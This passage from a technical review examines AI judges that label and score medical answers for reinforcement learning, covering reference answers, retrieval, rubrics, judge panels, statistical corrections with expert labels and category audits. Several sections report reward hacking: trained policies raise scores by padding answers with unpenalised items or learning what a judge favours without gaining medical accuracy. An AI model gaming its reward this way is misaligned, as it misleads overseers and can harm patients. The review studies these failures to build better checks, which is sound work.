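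Hua and colleagues responded by having the judge check the list for contradictions with the case or with basic medical knowledge. When the original report named diseases that doctors had considered and rejected, the judge also received those, and a diagnosis that also matched most of them was too vague to count. Either fault removed the reward for the diagnosis and added a penalty of 0.3.

With these checks in place, the trained policy did well against larger models. Three AI judges that had taken no part in training scored 386 new cases, and a human expert scored 50 of them:

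| Model | True diagnosis in first list, AI judges | Same, human expert | Correct final diagnosis, AI judges | Same, human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy (7B) | 64.8% | 68% | 38.2% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.3% | 52% | 31.4% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.4% | 58% | 45.0% | 44% |

The expert broadly confirmed the AI judges' scores. The trained policy was best at including the true disease in its first list of diagnoses, which averaged about seven. It was worse than the largest model at choosing the final diagnosis after seeing more test results. Its score on a general medical exam in English fell from 53.5% before training to 52.5%, and its score in Chinese barely changed. Training apparently improved how the policy worked through a case but didn't add to its medical knowledge.

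### What separates the successes from the failures

Models improved most clearly when the judge relied on more than its own preference between two answers. The best evidence comes from comparisons within single studies, because the policy started from the same point each time. Training on gpt-3.5-turbo's labels lowered the quality of answers until some of the labels were corrected using standard answers. Training on GPT-4's labels discouraged the model from asking patients questions until a consultation plan was used to reward those questions. HuatuoGPT's judge could also consult a doctor's diagnosis, but nobody tested how much that helped.

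However, giving the judge information about what a good answer contains did not prevent harmful additions. The strong judge had a detailed rubric and the pathology judge had the true diagnosis, but both policies scored higher by adding material that the reward did not penalise. The pathology researchers dealt with this by defining what should lose marks. A medical reward would need a list of dangerous claims as well as desirable ones, and nobody can list every dangerous claim in advance.

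The successes and failures also differ in how hard the researchers looked for harm. They found the losses when they measured a quality that the reward did not cover, such as whether an answer was satisfactory, how many symptoms the policy discovered, or how well an answer did when judged without its rubric. Physicians compared HuatuoGPT only with other models, so their verdicts could not have revealed a similar loss from its reinforcement learning. None of these experiments had clinicians count a policy's false medical statements before and after training, which would be the most direct test of whether AI feedback had made it less accurate.

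## Giving the judge reference answers, sources and rubrics

A judge comparing the two warfarin answers unaided has to recall whether co-trimoxazole is dangerous with warfarin. If its prompt contains the correct advice, it only has to check which answer agrees with it. In Krumdick and colleagues' finance experiment, providing correct answers made judges far more reliable on questions they could not answer themselves.

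*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) prints the instructions for a medical judge that receives a question, one claim from an answer and a quotation from a clinical guideline. The judge must use only the quotation as evidence, not its own knowledge. If the quotation contradicts any part of the claim, the verdict is "contradicted", even if the quotation supports the rest. A judge can follow these rules without knowing any pharmacology, but it then can't tell if the guideline is wrong.

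### Three aids for the warfarin question

The simplest aid is a reference answer. Suppose a pharmacist has written: "Co-trimoxazole can cause serious bleeding in people on warfarin. Speak to your prescriber before taking it." The judge picks out the two points and looks for them in each answer. Answer A contradicts the first and lacks the second, while Answer B contains both, so the judge prefers B.

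Retrieval works even if nobody has answered the question in advance. A program turns the patient's question into a search query, ranks passages from guidelines or a drug database, and puts the best few in the judge's prompt. The judge splits each answer into separate claims and marks each one as supported, contradicted or not covered. A passage on the interaction contradicts Answer A's claim that the drugs are safe together and supports Answer B's warning. The search may miss the right passage, or the judge may misread it.

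A question-specific rubric exposes omissions better than the other two aids. A claim-by-claim check against a drug database might find no errors in a version of Answer A that simply left out the bleeding risk, but that version would lose points under a rubric that requires the warning.

### When the reference is incomplete

Comparing an answer with a reference works well when the correct answer is short. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, an AI evaluator of diagnoses agreed with a physician on 96.5% of 200 cases. Most disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, as with "pneumonia" versus "possible lung infection or tumor progression".

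A patient's question can have more than one good answer. A judge with the pharmacist's reference might reject an answer that sends the patient to the clinic that monitors their warfarin, although that is also good advice. Feng and colleagues measured this effect on 26 general-knowledge answers that were labelled wrong based on the references but that human annotators found correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 for judges also given retrieved facts.

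The researchers then built a grader that accepts any answer matching the reference and checks the rest against retrieved facts. It searches using only the question, so a wrong answer can't steer it towards passages that seem to support that answer. On new questions, correct answers lost 8% of the credit they deserved, compared with 16% to 20% under three judges that had only references. Wrong answers received 7% of full credit, about the same as under two of those judges but more than the 3% under the third. Retrieved facts therefore helped the grader recognise many correct answers, but giving credit to wrong ones matters more when they concern a drug.

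### Checking claims against sources

*CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a small system that checks spoken legal and clinical claims. With retrieval, the system was right on 80.1% of 141 test claims and made five serious errors. Without retrieval, the same model was right on about 60% and made 20 serious errors, because it was often confidently wrong about state traffic law.

In most of the remaining errors, the system wrongly abstained, marking 23 claims as not covered although its sources settled them. In 13 of these cases, the search had missed the relevant passage. Using plain keyword matching for the search lowered accuracy by 14 points. For the warfarin patient, a keyword search could miss the relevant guideline if the question uses the brand name Bactrim and the guideline uses the generic name, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

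Having the judge restate the claim and quote the source before comparing them reduced its serious errors from 13 to five, though it was right just as often when it gave a verdict directly. In ten of the 13 errors, the judge rejected a true claim, usually one with a negation such as "don't need", and the extra steps prevented most of these errors. Medical advice contains many negations, so the same precaution seems sensible there.

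Tests on medical texts mostly report agreement with experts rather than separate error rates for retrieval and verdict:

- *Literature.* In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a panel of five models checked facts in summaries of cancer research against each paper's title and abstract. The panel agreed best with human experts (a kappa of 0.67) when four of the five models had to accept a fact. Requiring more models to agree also reduced the share of unsupported facts that got through.
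- *Patient records.* The review *Artificial Authority* gives figures for the strong agreement that Croxford and colleagues found on summaries of patient records. Scores by OpenAI's o3-mini had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. The scores covered nine qualities, including organisation, so they don't show how many false statements it missed.

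In both tests the judge already had the right document, so neither shows what happens when a search fails. Even with retrieval, the verdict can be wrong. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) compared models that assess biomedical claims, using a deliberately difficult sample. Models using retrieved text gave better supporting evidence, but fine-tuned models reached the correct verdict more often.

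A second judge is a weak check on the first if both read the same passages. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), GPT-5.4 reviewed 300 claims that another model had accepted, and agreed on 289. If the search had returned an outdated or irrelevant passage, both models would have relied on it. The researchers therefore had a clinician assess 100 of the accepted claims without seeing either model's verdict.

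Citations need a separate check because a judge can't tell from the text alone whether a cited paper exists. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) had three AI judges rate how verifiable medical answers were. Without outside data, their ratings reflected how plausible the citations looked. The researchers then gave the judges a report from PubMed, the medical literature database, showing which cited papers existed and whether they were relevant.

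A real and current source may still not fit the patient. A guideline might allow co-trimoxazole with warfarin if a clinic tests the patient's blood within days. A judge could mark "you can take them together" as supported even though this patient has no test booked. Better retrieval can't correct that verdict if the patient never mentioned that no test was booked.

### Rewarding abstention in legal answers

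Preference labels usually have no way to record that the evidence doesn't settle a question. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer answers that admit this. They started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they made six sets of passages, three containing the passage that answers it and three without it. Four models then answered from these passages, and an AI judge labelled the answers.

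When the right passage was present, the preferred answer was the one that attempted the question, then the one more faithful to the passages, then the more correct, then the more complete. When it was absent, an abstention beat any attempt. This produced 1,220 preference pairs. The researchers used some of them to train Ministral-8B, a small language model, and tested how often it scored the preferred answer higher:

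| Training pairs | Accuracy on legal test pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal | 61.9% |
| General questions with sources | 67.6% |
| General, plus legal pairs balanced for length | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs helped little, apparently because the difference in length between short abstentions and long answers interfered with training. The gain came after the researchers rewrote refusals and rejected answers to match the preferred answers in length and structure.

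Some of the improvement carried over to United States law. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, the untrained model almost always chose "Yes", so it was right on every question where the answer was "Yes" and on 0.3% of those where it was "No". After training, it was right on 61% of the "Yes" questions and 74% of the "No" questions. On bar exam questions, accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, well within the margin of error. The ability to follow a source seems to transfer between legal systems more easily than legal reasoning does.

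Franzone and colleagues did not have lawyers check the labels, and they did not use the reward models to train a policy. Their order of preference would also need care in medicine because it puts faithfulness before correctness, so an answer that repeats an outdated guideline would beat a correct answer that departs from it.

### Rubrics written with and without a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues tested how much a model needs a correct answer to write a useful rubric. Their medical dataset has 20,166 questions, half of them about diagnosis, with an average of 7.5 rubric criteria per question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection, and the rubric requires answers to recommend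 the same amount. A judge can check for that number without knowing the right dose, but if the reference were wrong, the rubric would penalise every correct answer.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
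| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics led to scores 3.9 points higher when the model had a reference answer. Using a better model to write the rubrics made up part of that difference. Without references, the policy scored 34.2% with GPT-4o's rubrics and between 31.1% and 32.7% with rubrics from five other models.

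Differences of about a point mean little here, because rubrics that the same model wrote from reference answers gave 37.2% in another run instead of 35.9%. GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the rewards, also scored the policies in the main experiments, so some of the gains may come from learning what that judge tends to score highly.

Without the pitfalls, the criteria that describe mistakes to avoid, the score was 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models have trouble anticipating which mistakes matter. The bicarbonate rubric supports this. Its only pitfall describes an answer that doesn't mention the risk of overcorrection, so a judge that gave points for every criterion met could reward the omission.

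### Consensus rubrics

A model that thinks warfarin and co-trimoxazole are safe together will write a rubric with the same error, and the judge will then apply it to every answer. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, tried to reduce this risk by requiring three models to agree on each criterion:

1. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write 20 to 30 criteria, using the question and any available reference material.
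2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro removes criteria that contain errors and groups those that mean the same thing.
3. A criterion survives only if all three models proposed it. The final rubric has at most ten of these, plus two general criteria on factual correctness and appropriateness.

The judge, Qwen3-32B, scores an answer on each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). The reward is the average of these scores, minus a penalty for very long answers. On a criterion about bleeding, Answer B would get +1, Answer A would get −1, and an answer that didn't mention bleeding would get 0. A yes-or-no judge would give the last two the same mark.

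The model being trained writes eight answers to each question. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them under group-relative training. In that case, the researchers divide the eight into four pairs, and the judge compares each pair in both orders. If it picks the same winner twice, training encourages that answer and discourages the other. In one tied group, the judge had marked two answers to a question about radiation as meeting all seven criteria, although one gave a dose rate 3,600 times too high. One criterion stated the correct figure, so the judge had misread the answer. When it compared the two answers directly, it chose the correct one both times.

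The judge produced a usable preference for only 120 of 3,388 pairs. It rated 2,923 pairs as equal and gave different verdicts on 314 when their order changed.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard | Average of six medical tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 46.0 |
| Rubrics from one model | 23.6 to 26.0 | 47.5 to 48.9 |
| Consensus rubrics | 32.7 | 49.3 |
| Consensus rubrics, wrong content marked −1 | 36.4 | 51.5 |
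| The same, with pairwise comparison of ties | 39.0 | 51.8 |

Nearly all the improvement in the last column comes from one of the six tests, HealthBench Hard, which is a difficult part of HealthBench. The average of the other five rose only from 53.9 to 54.3. The policy apparently learned to cover what physicians look for without gaining much medical knowledge. Each version was trained only once.

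Two medical experts compared the criteria for 17 questions without knowing where the criteria came from. They rated 99% of the consensus criteria as clinically relevant, compared with 86% to 87% of those from a single model. Almost none were medically wrong in either group (0% and 1.5%). The study did not count important criteria that were missing, because the experts rated only those they were shown. Requiring all three models to agree makes such gaps more likely, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. If only one model listed the warfarin interaction, the rubric would omit the warning about bleeding.

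### Physicians' rubrics and models' rubrics

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written and physician-revised rubrics on a larger scale. GPT-5.1 drafted rubrics for 7,034 real medical questions. For each question, it received two answers and the majority preference of three physicians, so even the drafts drew on medical expertise. One physician then suggested corrections, and a second had to approve them.

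The 111 physicians worked 632 hours on the project for $15,173, or about $2.16 per question. The cost was low because they were paid $24 an hour, and at $100 an hour it would be about $9.

The researchers also condensed the finished rubrics into 119 general principles, which GPT-5.1 could turn into criteria for new questions. They trained Qwen3-4B on each kind of rubric:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
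|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Written from the principles | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Written from the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

Physicians' revisions raised the HealthBench score by 4.1 points and the reasoning score by 6.9, but the unrevised drafts led to a higher score for safety and ethics. Rubrics written from the principles did about as well on HealthBench as those that physicians had revised one by one. *Health-SCORE* (2026) similarly turns physician-validated rubrics into general criteria for training.

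General principles capture physicians' priorities, such as stating when to seek urgent care, but not the facts of each case. A principle might require an answer to mention drug interactions, but GPT-5.1 would still need the fact that co-trimoxazole interacts with warfarin. Physicians' time is probably best spent on questions where a model is likely to lack such a fact, though neither this study nor the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues tested that directly.

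### How the points are added up

Even good criteria can produce a bad reward if their scores are combined badly. Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that their policy's answers got worse because the rubrics rarely penalised errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds that the usual way of combining criterion scores, a weighted sum, can cause much of the decline. Training Qwen3-4B on such a sum raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria that test whether an answer gets the main decision right.

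The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording alone changed it by about one point.

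Their remedy is to group related criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets all of them. In the warfarin rubric from the first section, an answer that omits only the bleeding warning earns 1.9 of 2.9 points, or 0.66. If the rubric grouped that warning with the call to the prescriber and the ban on calling the combination safe, the same answer would earn 0.10. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer has a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care.

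With grouped criteria and failure clauses, the score on the main decision was 36.8 instead of 26.0, and the HealthBench score also rose. The policy still did worse on that decision than before training. An AI judge applied the criteria in all these tests, and grouping can magnify a judge's misreadings. If the judge recognises each of three points 90% of the time, independently, it will credit a perfect answer with all three only 73% of the time.

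Even when the criteria are sound, judges still often misread answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for points a judge gives to an answer that lacks the required information. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI judges matched physicians on 73% to 84% of 50 HealthBench verdicts, while individual physicians matched their colleagues on about 87%. With so few verdicts, the difference could be due to chance.

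### Errors that remain

Each aid corrects a different part of the judge's work:

| Judge's error | Reference answer | Retrieved source | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks a fact | Corrected if the reference includes it | Corrected if the search finds it | Corrected if the writer knew it |
| Overlooks an omission | Corrected for points in the reference | Usually remains | Corrected for listed points |
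| Accepts a false extra claim | Remains unless it conflicts with the reference | Corrected if the source covers it | Remains unless a criterion forbids it |
| Misreads the answer | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Lacks details about the patient | Remains | Remains | A criterion can require the answer to ask |

If an incomplete reference makes the judge reject correct answers, this may only delay the policy's learning, as in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. An outdated reference is worse because it leads the judge to reward the old advice every time, much like the wrong reference answers that made Zhu and Kang's model less accurate.

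## Checking and correcting AI labels with expert labels

References, sources and rubrics reduce an AI judge's errors but don't show how many remain. Qualified people have to measure the remaining errors, and their time is scarce. But a physician who checks 100 answers can correct an estimate based on 10,000 AI verdicts.

### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a judge has graded 10,000 of a policy's answers and passed 88% of them. A physician then grades 100 of these answers, drawn at random. The physician fails nine answers that the judge passed and passes one that the judge failed. The judge therefore overstated the pass rate in this sample by eight percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 80%.

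Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, the formula is

estimate = judge's mean score on all cases + mean of (expert's score − judge's score) on the checked cases

A lenient judge raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount on average. So as long as the experts check a random sample, the estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the judge is.

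How much expert work the judge saves depends on how often it disagrees with the experts. Suppose a policy has a true pass rate of 80% and the judge errs on 10% of cases, equally in both directions. With expert labels alone, the variance per label would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In the corrected estimate, expert labels are used only to measure the difference between the experts' scores and the judge's. That difference is +1 on 5% of cases, −1 on another 5% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.10. The judge's own average adds almost no variance because it covers so many cases. With 100 expert labels, the standard error therefore falls from 4.0 percentage points to 3.2, which would take about 160 expert labels without the judge.

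Giving the judge's scores only partial weight in the formula reduces the variance further. At the best weight, about 0.69 in this example, the variance falls to 0.084, and 100 expert labels give as precise an estimate as about 190 would without the judge's scores.

With a less accurate judge, the simple formula can give a less precise estimate than the expert labels alone. If the judge errs on 20% of cases, again equally in both directions, the variance per label rises to 0.20, above that of the expert labels alone. The best weight is then 0.375, which makes the estimate from 100 expert labels only as precise as one from 116 expert labels without the judge.

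### A limit on the savings

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how many expert labels any such correction can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts', adding the judge's scores makes a set of expert labels at most as informative as a set 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as large. When the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates answers correctly, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of expert labels needed, however many scores it supplies.

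In the example, the judge that errs on 20% of cases is exactly as accurate as the policy, so this limit applies to it. The judge that errs on 10% is more accurate than the policy and could in principle save more, but still falls short of a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues also tested real models on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. The best possible factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

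An AI judge can agree with experts at a high rate without reducing the number of expert labels needed. If a policy is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes 95% of the policy's answers at random agrees with the experts on 90.5% of them but saves no expert labels.

The theorem does not rule out larger savings when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as it can be for a judge with a reliable reference answer. It also assumes that experts check cases uniformly at random.

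This result is about measuring a policy's average score, so it doesn't directly limit how much AI labels can contribute to training. It does suggest that as a policy catches up with its judge, confirming further progress will take at least half as many expert labels as it would without the judge. Correcting the average also wouldn't fix the training signal, because subtracting eight points from every answer's score doesn't change which of any two answers is preferred. Expert labels can improve training only if they change which answers the policy learns to favour.

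### Correcting each training step

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply a similar correction to the gradient, the change to a model's weights that a batch of labels calls for. In a simplified version of their method, the update is

update = judge's gradient on a large batch + a × (expert gradient − judge's gradient, both on a small checked batch)

When a is 1, the correction removes the judge's bias on average, as in the estimate of the pass rate. But a correction based on a handful of expert labels is noisy, and adding AI labels cannot reduce the noise below a level set by the number of expert labels. When a is 0, training treats the judge's labels as correct.

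ABC-Align deliberately leaves in some bias if that removes enough noise. The full method also adjusts the weight on the large batch, and with both weights at their best values,

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the size of the judge's bias in the gradient, n is the number of expert labels in the batch, and S is the part of their noise that the judge's labels can't help remove. If B² equals S/n, a is one half. A more biased judge or a larger set of expert labels brings it closer to 1. The method adjusts a during training.

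Frankel and colleagues tested this on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs. They kept the original labels for 5% of the pairs and had small reward models label the rest. They then trained the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter reward model, with these accuracies on held-out pairs:

| Source of AI labels | Agreement with original labels | Original labels only | Both kinds pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
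|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the two kinds of label without correction did harm when the AI labels were poor, and both corrections prevented this. The size of ABC-Align's advantage is less certain. Labels that agree with the originals only half the time should provide no useful information, yet accuracy rose by five points when they were used (last row). The second-best source of labels also gave a better result than the best source. Differences of a few points may therefore come from variation between runs or from some other effect of the method.

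In a test with direct preference optimisation, ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy with 5% of the original labels, while training on original labels alone reached 68% with 30% of them. Frankel and colleagues made the AI labels for this test by flipping 10% of the original labels at random, and random errors are the easiest kind to correct.

None of these experiments used medical data, and a rare knowledge gap would be a hard case for the method. For example, the hypothetical Judge S is wrong on 80% of drug interactions. If interactions make up 5% of the data, 100 expert labels will include about five of them, so the correction for interactions would depend on about four disagreements. The method also applies the same weight a to the whole batch. If the judge's average bias is small, the method will rely mostly on its labels, even for interactions.

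### Correcting for a known error rate

A cheaper approach uses expert labels only to estimate how often the judge is wrong, then changes the loss to allow for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived such a loss for direct preference optimisation, and it also works for reward models. If the judge reverses a share ε of its labels, the corrected loss is

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) × L(w, l) − ε × L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2ε)

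L(w, l) is the ordinary loss when w is labeled the winner, and L(l, w) is the loss for the opposite label. When ε is 0.2, the formula gives 1.33 × L(w, l) − 0.33 × L(l, w). The second term cancels the effect of reversed labels on average, so the formula's average over correct and reversed labels equals the ordinary loss on correct labels.

The correction requires more labels as ε rises. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's error that grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε). When ε is 0.2, keeping the bound the same as when ε is 0 takes about 2.8 times as many labels.

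The formula assumes that ε is below one half, that the developer knows it, and that it is the same for every question. In practice, developers can choose ε by testing several values on held-out data. A gap in the judge's medical knowledge violates the third assumption, because the judge's chance of error then depends on the subject.

Judge S errs on 8.75% of all pairs, so a developer who measured its overall error rate would set ε to 0.0875. On interactions, only 20% of its labels favour the right answer. The corrected loss treats that share as

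(0.20 − 0.0875) / (1 − 2 × 0.0875) = 0.136

The reward model then puts the wrong answer 1.85 points ahead, compared with 1.39 without the correction. The formula assumes that the judge is usually right and that occasional reversals have weakened its preferences, so it strengthens the majority verdict even on interactions, where that verdict is wrong.

The statistical correction that failed in Zhu and Kang's maths experiment had the same weakness. If a developer knew that 80% of the judge's labels on interactions were wrong, reversing them all would leave 20% wrong. But the developer would need expert labels on interactions specifically to learn that rate.

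Developers can also train the judge on expert labels. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes a small judge that improved with just 93 physician-scored responses to two clinical cases. That may be enough to teach a judge how strictly physicians score, but two cases can't teach it the facts it lacks about other drugs and diseases.

### Panels of judges

If experts are too expensive, a developer might use several AI judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges each err 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) estimates that the error would be 11.4% if the judges came from one model family. That figure was calculated from an assumed correlation, not measured on clinical tasks.

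Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation on general tasks. Nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people and calculated

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

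where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On preference pairs with known winners, a task closer to RLAIF, the panel reached 92.7% and the best judge 95.5%. Without reliable labels, a developer can't know which judge is best, so using a panel may still be safer than picking a single judge.

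Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Having the judges reason in writing raised the correlation (φ) to 0.46. More elaborate ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, except for one unstable method that helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

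Results in medicine are mixed. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges and specialists generally agreed on which AI tool was best but not on how to rank the others. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, but −0.067 for a panel of models. Bokov and colleagues also cite work in which panels brought only limited improvement in agreement with clinicians.

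By contrast, in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of AI judges agreed with the original expert panels on diagnoses more closely than a second group of human experts did. The second group scored only 30 cases, compared with 300 for the AI panel, so the comparison with humans is imprecise. Still, the result shows that a panel of AI judges can be useful on some clinical tasks.

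### Sending doubtful cases to experts

Disagreement within a panel can also show which labels experts should check. Kohli's judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and their majority was wrong on 37% of those, compared with 9.1% of the 319 unanimous pairs. Sending every disputed pair to an expert would have caught about 251 of the 280 errors, but experts would have had to label two-thirds of the data. The other 29 errors would have remained because the judges were unanimous on those pairs. If their errors had been independent, the judges would have been unanimously wrong on almost no pairs.

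AI graders also share errors on medical criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined HealthBench verdicts on which a cheaper type of grader was confident and wrong. Three language models repeated the wrong answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected if their errors were independent.

If no judge on a panel has learned that co-trimoxazole is dangerous with warfarin, they may all confidently prefer Answer A. A rule that sends disputed or uncertain pairs to a pharmacist would then not send this pair. Relying on one judge's stated uncertainty has the same weakness, and the best judges in the German exam study never abstained.

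Routing is still worthwhile for the errors it can catch. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy learned from its own most common answers, a method that tends to collapse. Obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose those problems selectively, but not when they chose at random.

Occasional correction may not be enough once the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also review, replacing the faulty reward with a perfect one at every tenth step allowed policies that had stalled to keep learning. Preventing a complete collapse took a perfect reward at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty reward favoured. Correcting a medical model that often would require physicians to grade half of a normal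 training run, which they could not do.

A developer who uses routing therefore also needs experts to check a random sample of the confident, undisputed labels, and needs to calculate separate error rates for the disputed and undisputed groups. Suppose 20% of labels are disputed, and experts find errors in 30% of the disputed labels and 4% of the undisputed ones. The overall error rate is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.04, or 9.2%. A developer who checked only the disputed labels would estimate the error rate at 30% and miss the errors in the undisputed group, which make up about a third of the total.

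### Ruling out rare errors

A random sample can show that a serious error is rare, but the required sample grows quickly. If the judge prefers a dangerous answer at a rate r, the chance of finding no such case among n checked cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

upper bound on the error rate = 3 / n

With no errors in n cases, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below this bound.

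| Bound on the error rate | Cases to check, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

One physician would need 250 hours to review 3,000 cases at five minutes each. Because physicians also disagree, each case may need two or three of them for a dependable verdict. If they find one error in the 3,000 cases, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 0.16%, and bringing it back to 0.1% would take about 4,700 cases in total.

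AI labels don't help much here. If a policy gives safe advice 99.9% of the time, almost any AI judge will make mistakes more often than the policy does. Dorner and colleagues' limit then applies, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed to estimate the policy's safety rate with a given precision.

The judge can have a low overall error rate and still be wrong every time in one category. If one question in 2,000 concerns a particular interaction, a sample of 3,000 would contain only one or two such questions. Bounding the error rate at 1% in each of 20 clinical categories takes 300 cases per category with no judge errors, or 6,000 in total.

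### Auditing by clinical category

Large knowledge gaps are much cheaper to find than rare errors. In 100 randomly chosen pairs, Judge S would make about nine mistakes, roughly four of them on interactions, which a reviewer could easily mistake for scattered slips. In 30 pairs that all concern interactions, it would make about 24. An audit should therefore draw a separate sample from each category:

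1. Divide the questions into clinical categories, such as drug interactions, doses, pregnancy and urgent symptoms.
2. In each category, take a random sample of pairs that the policy has written recently.
3. Have at least two physicians label each pair without seeing the judge's verdict.
4. For each category, record how often the judge preferred a dangerous answer, how often it rejected a good one, and the upper bound on each rate.
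5. Decide before the audit what error rate will take a category away from the judge and give it to experts.

It is also useful to sort errors by type. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) examines AI agents that work in electronic health records. The researcher planted eight types of clinical error in correct sequences of actions, and judges caught some types more readily than others. Medical specialisation did not necessarily help, but judges needed to see what the record system had returned to detect errors that the final answer hid.

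Planting errors is an inexpensive way to test an AI judge of medical answers before physicians review its labels. A pharmacist could write a correct answer about warfarin, then delete the bleeding warning from one copy and add a false assurance of safety to another. Both copies are clearly worse than the original, so a judge that misses either change has made a definite error. A judge that catches both may still miss the subtler errors that a trained policy makes.

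Automatic checks can also help rule out unreliable AI judges before the experts start. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) checked five judges for missing scores, unusual disagreement and favouritism towards related models. The checks exposed truncated answers and hallucination warnings that only one judge raised. But DeShong and colleagues note that judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. They propose keeping a judge only if its agreement with experts is indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other, a test they have not yet carried out.

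A single audit is not enough, because the judge's accuracy can change as the policy's answers change. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. For a medical policy, adding audits in between seems sensible, especially after a sudden rise in reward or answer length. Auditing 20 categories with 30 pairs each at five points in training takes 3,000 pairs. Thirty pairs are enough to find a category that the judge mostly gets wrong, but if the judge makes no errors on them, they show only that its error rate in that category is below about 10%.

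Developers should keep the labels from these audits out of training. If a developer uses them to correct the judge and then tests it on the same pairs, the judge will look more accurate than it is on new pairs.
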